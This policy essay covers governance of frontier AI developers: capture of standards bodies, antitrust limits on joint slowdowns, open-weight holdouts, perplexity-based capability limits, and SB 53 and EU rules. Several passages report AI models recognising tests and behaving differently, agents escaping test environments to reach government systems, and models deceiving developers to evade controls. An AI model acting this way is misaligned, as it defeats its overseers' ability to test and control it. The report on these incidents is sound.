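Capture happens when a body that is supposed to protect the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies that led a standards body would control it from the start, without having to capture it. They could set a pass mark that their own models already meet, or test for dangers they have under control and neglect the others. They could do this in good faith, because people tend to think that the precautions they already take are the sensible ones.

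The rules could also keep out rivals, which is the worry behind Aidan Gomez's "cartel" accusation. If each model needed a $5 million audit, one audit would equal 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 25% for one that takes in $20 million. Hassabis would exempt models below a capability threshold, which protects most small companies but not those whose models are good enough to compete with the leaders.

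Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry about a rule that safeguards must keep working after release. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, so the rule might effectively ban the most capable ones. A ban might be justified if such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would also eliminate competitors of the companies that wrote the rule. Who gains from the rule doesn't show whether it is justified, so outsiders need to see the evidence of danger and know that someone without a commercial interest has examined it.

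Defenders of self-regulation can fairly reply that government agencies get captured too. The economist George Stigler developed the modern theory of capture in 1971 to explain why government regulation so often benefited the industries it covered. Companies lobby agencies, supply much of the information they use and hire their former staff. A government regulator for AI would face all of this and would depend on a few companies for its technical knowledge.

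Voters, courts and legislators have some control over a government agency, and it usually has to publish its proposed rules for comment. A private body can choose to adopt similar protections. FINRA's board, for instance, has more members from outside the industry than from within it. The Standards Authority could do the same, reserve seats for smaller and open-weight developers, and publish the reasons for every standard. People who know about the plan have said little about the Authority's board, so it is too early to call it captured by the industry, though some worry that it will become a barrier to competitors.

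Critics also fear that a voluntary body will delay a law by making the problem look solved. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not fix anything. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the White House meeting that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Stan reports that Bill Gates also considers self-regulation inadequate. In December he asked Congress to create a separate AI regulator.

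It is hard to show that the new voluntary agreements have delayed legislation so far. Congress had failed to pass a frontier AI law long before the Joint Commitment, and Democrats, who will lead the next Congress, may be more willing to try. But opponents of such a law can now cite the commitment when they argue that it is unnecessary. Voluntary rules can also help lawmakers by showing them what works, as the DNA synthesis companies' screening protocol did, although federal certification of suppliers came 17 years later.

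## What could block agreement in frontier AI that did not block it in genomics?

Two American officials helped to change Germany's policy on genome data with a single letter, but nobody has similar influence over a frontier AI developer. Developers also sell competing products, so competition law limits what they can agree to, and some of their findings are dangerous to publish. Problems like these could defeat an agreement that seemed workable, including the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards authority.

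### Substitutes for a paymaster

A genome laboratory that ignored the NIH and the Wellcome Trust had few other sources of funding. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors, customers and, at Google and Meta, the profits of older businesses. None of this money has been conditional on safety testing.

Cloud providers look like the closest substitute, because few companies can supply enough computing power to train a frontier model. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest clouds, also build models and have invested in developers that rent from them. A provider that cut off one of these developers for skipping a test would lose a customer and damage its own investment. A developer that was also a competitor would probably sue.

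A milder condition is more realistic. Cloud companies that sell other developers' models could refuse to list any model in their catalogues without a completed test report. This would be easy to check, like the Protein Data Bank code that journals require, although a developer could still sell the model directly.

Insurers are more independent. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) noted that cyber insurers were adapting their policies after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes harm from AI has no reason to care how carefully a developer tests. One that covers it could charge careful developers less, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for plants with good safety grades.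 But insurers have no long record of claims to help them price a rare catastrophe, and a rich developer can go without insurance.

Large customers can require testing in their contracts, and they have a direct interest in whether an agent stays within its permissions on their own computers. They have much less interest in whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological virus. A bank would suffer no more from such a virus than anyone else, so it is unlikely to pay extra to prevent it.

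Investors may soon matter more. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic has since filed its prospectus. If a company's prospectus says that it tests every model before release, and it doesn't, investors can sue. But most shareholders will probably care more about revenue, and a company can avoid the risk of a lawsuit by promising little.

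Governments are the most promising substitute because they buy AI services and are supposed to care about harm to the public. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order showed that a purchasing rule can reach AI developers, though it was not aimed at dangerous capabilities. The November 2026 rule on synthetic DNA is a better example to follow because it requires federally funded researchers to buy from certified suppliers. A similar rule for AI could accept one certificate from an independent tester, and insurers and cloud catalogues could use the same certificate. Each of these organizations has limited influence alone, but losing access to all of them at once would matter to a developer.

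### What rivals may lawfully agree

The genome laboratories agreed to produce data faster and give them away, which gave competition authorities little reason to object. AI developers that jointly hold back a model are agreeing to sell less or to sell later. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds almost automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output.

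Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court said the law does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who say they must slow down together because racing is dangerous are making a similar argument.

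Four consumers have filed an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that the alleged victims are paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements alone may not prove an agreement, since companies can lawfully reach the same decision separately. But the case gives every developer's lawyers a reason to advise against discussing release dates with a rival.

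The risk varies greatly with what the companies agree to do. The ratings below are judgements based on how American courts have treated similar agreements.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a shared test method | Low | Anyone can use it, and each company still decides when to release |
| Warn one another about an attack on their models | Low | Safe if they keep prices and launch plans out of it |
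| Set a common pass mark for membership | Moderate | It could exclude a competitor's product |
| Delay releases together or cap capability | High | It limits what customers can buy |

Standard-setting has also led to antitrust litigation. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited new members to the association that wrote an influential American safety code, so that they would vote against allowing plastic pipe. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity from antitrust liability. If closed-model developers wrote a standard that no open-weight model could meet, they would need good evidence of danger and a fair process.

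Under European guidance from 2023, a standard usually raises no competition problem if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can access the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. This is awkward for a safety body, because a voluntary standard carries the least legal risk but is also the least likely to change what companies do.

Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the companies mainly want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether they were sincere in seeking both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust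 Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. They probably can for shared tests, but a joint delay is harder because the safety measure is itself the restraint on trade.

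A narrow exemption would help companies share warnings. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 to protect AI companies that share information about threats. Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would object to a new testing standard.

The government could use the Defense Production Act to arrange joint delays. The Act lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials supervise these agreements, which partly answers the objection that companies would use a slowdown to protect their profits. But the administration would have to want a slowdown, and the present one has shown little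 sign of that.

### Developers that stay out

A holdout can do more damage in frontier AI than in genomics. Celera kept its genome data from the public project, but it could not make the public data less useful. In AI, if six developers block requests for help with a cyberattack and a seventh does not, the attacker will use the seventh developer's model.

Developers of downloadable, or open-weight, models are now only months behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka estimated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

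The size of their lead limits what the leaders can achieve by agreeing among themselves. If they delay each release by 30 days for testing, they keep about two months of a three-month lead. If they stop for six months, the best downloadable model may overtake them. It also limits how long they can keep a dangerous ability out of general use. If a closed model could carry out a new kind of cyberattack in January, a downloadable model might manage it by August, and its users could strip out any safeguards. The leaders have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer than comparisons of released models suggest.

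Developers that refuse to join do so for different reasons. A developer of downloadable models cannot promise that its safeguards will stay in place after release. A Chinese laboratory would have to let an American-led body examine its best models while the United States restricts the chips it can buy. China's funders accepted daily release of genome data in 1999 because it got their scientists into the project, but a frontier AI agreement offers no comparable benefit. Seventeen Chinese companies did sign safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, so Chinese companies do not object to all voluntary rules.

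Meta's willingness to sign safety commitments seems to depend on who is asking. It refused to sign the European Union's code of practice in 2025 and opposed an industry standards body in 2026, but it signed the commitment that President Trump presented that September. Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and also publishes Ergo, the best American downloadable model, so a rule that assumed such models come only from companies outside the Forum would fail to cover it.

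The most practical remedy is to test hold-outs' models without their permission. Downloadable models are easier for outsiders to test than closed ones, because anyone can run them repeatedly and remove their safeguards. In September 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that agents based on one of them were 12 times as likely as agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions. A standards body could publish results from the same tests for members and non-members, which would at least stop a hold-out from hiding a bad score. But it could not prevent a model's release, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Only a law or the developer can require testing before release.

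### A measure everyone accepts

Genome laboratories agreed on what counted as an error, so they could debate whether a sequence was good enough. Each position in the DNA has one correct letter, so a second laboratory could count the mistakes. Checking the DNA also did not change it. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in use.

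AI safety has no agreed unit of error. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that many would rely on evaluations to decide whether a developer could continue, although small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter a model's score. They quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which said evaluations could not yet "act as a 'certification' function". They also cite an argument that testers should first decide what evidence would persuade a sceptical official, then design tests to look for it. For biological weapons, this might mean a trial of whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model than without it. Such a trial is slow and expensive, so it would be hard to repeat for every model.

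A standard that named a particular test would also soon stop distinguishing one frontier model from another, because scores approach the maximum as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that companies have stopped publishing their MMLU results.

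In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on more basic measurements, including perplexity, and not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

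log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Lower numbers are better. Developers calculate this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

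OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Crossing that range would take about eleven months at the old pace but less than seven weeks at the new one. If a committee needed three months to agree on a limit in that range, its members could already have passed it.

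Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

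Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data.

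Comparing companies' models is difficult even if nobody cheats. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/8. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 8. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. Measuring prediction per character instead of per token would remove most of this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily build a shared dataset for the comparison, though it would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

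Kaplan's third concern is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

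The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture later training and is hard to compare between laboratories. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's doubts but would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They add that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. A company that then quit could catch up very quickly, so the temptation to quit would grow the longer the limit held.

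*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, so for now there is nothing to enforce. Perplexity measures capability, so even a perfect perplexity measure would only show when a model needed closer examination. People would still have to judge whether the model's safeguards were adequate.

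The best available remedy is probably to use several measures and let outsiders take them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three that don't depend on a model's test results: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. This would make it harder for a company to choose the measure that makes it look best, although Anthropic would still choose the evaluators.

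### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Publishing a stretch of anonymous human DNA every night did almost no harm. When genomics produced a dangerous finding, a method for detecting one person in pooled data, the NIH could remove the vulnerable files within days. Some AI findings expose weaknesses in systems that millions of other people run and cannot fix that quickly.

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

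Anthropic and OpenAI explained the discoveries three days later in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government, the public faced no immediate threat, and the newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

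The case for secrecy is strong here because anyone who knew the method might be able to read private data until its owners changed their encryption. The companies did give defenders the most useful instruction, to switch to the new standards quickly. They justify the research by arguing that people come to trust systems that survive attempts to break them, and that adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway.

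Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithm affected by the encryption flaws they say their models found, so an organisation with a hundred systems can't tell which to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to the two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials had a say in what to disclose and when, and intelligence agencies also have uses for encryption that only they can break.

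Nobody outside the small group with access can check the December findings, whereas outsiders could check an earlier discovery. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them did little harm. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because its discoverers can share the code and anyone can check that it recovers the secret keys.

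Controlled access could close part of this gap. A few independent cryptographers could examine the work under the same secrecy rules and publish only whether it is genuine, how serious it is and how soon people need to act. The companies could also set a date for releasing the rest. Researchers who find flaws in software often give its maker 90 days before they publish. Encryption would need longer, but without a date, the secrecy can continue after the danger has passed.

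Outside reviewers would need the right to reveal whether their findings depend on evidence a company has removed. METR, a testing organisation, kept that right when it assessed Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had not kept the right to reveal whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, readers could not have known how much was missing. They still can't check whether each deletion protected the public or only Anthropic's lead.

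### What the law adds

Unlike the genome laboratories, AI developers have no funders who could take the place of a law. Several remedies for the other obstacles also require government action. California and the European Union have begun to provide some of the necessary authority.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most strictly to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois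 have adopted similar frameworks.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the event generally has to involve a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. Discovering a flaw in mathematics is not an incident, so the cryptography findings probably wouldn't qualify either, and the companies reported them by choice. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

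The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code of practice. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to be in this group. The code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories promise to send regulators a risk report for each model, use outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

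A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it still has to comply with the Act another way. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, while California's law does not give the state an equivalent power.

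Britain has no equivalent law, although its AI Security Institute is among the most experienced government testers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the laws that apply to AI as patchy and confused. It also complained that developers could pass liability on to the often less powerful organisations that use their products.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in how Britain deals with frontier AI. The committee, made up of members of the House of Commons, wrote that recent incidents had damaged public trust, including cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The gaps include:

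- legal powers for officials to get access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- controls on training and on models that companies use internally
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory incident reports
- a power to stop dangerous development or release

A voluntary body could do some of this for its members, such as checking safety claims and collecting incident reports. It could not demand access to a non-member's model or stop its release. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would matter most for downloadable models. The government does not have to accept these recommendations.

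So far, law has mostly strengthened voluntary standards. SB 53 requires companies to keep promises they write themselves, and the European code gives them a detailed standard that the Act lacks. Neither law would work well without people who know how to test a model, and many of them work for developers or in small testing organisations. A good voluntary standard gives regulators something specific to adopt, but the law may also make a weak standard official.

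A new law can also remove a backstop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei has since set out principles for legislation, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A federal law with those provisions could bind Meta and every other American hold-out. A federal law that overrode SB 53 without including them would leave developers with fewer enforceable duties than they have now.
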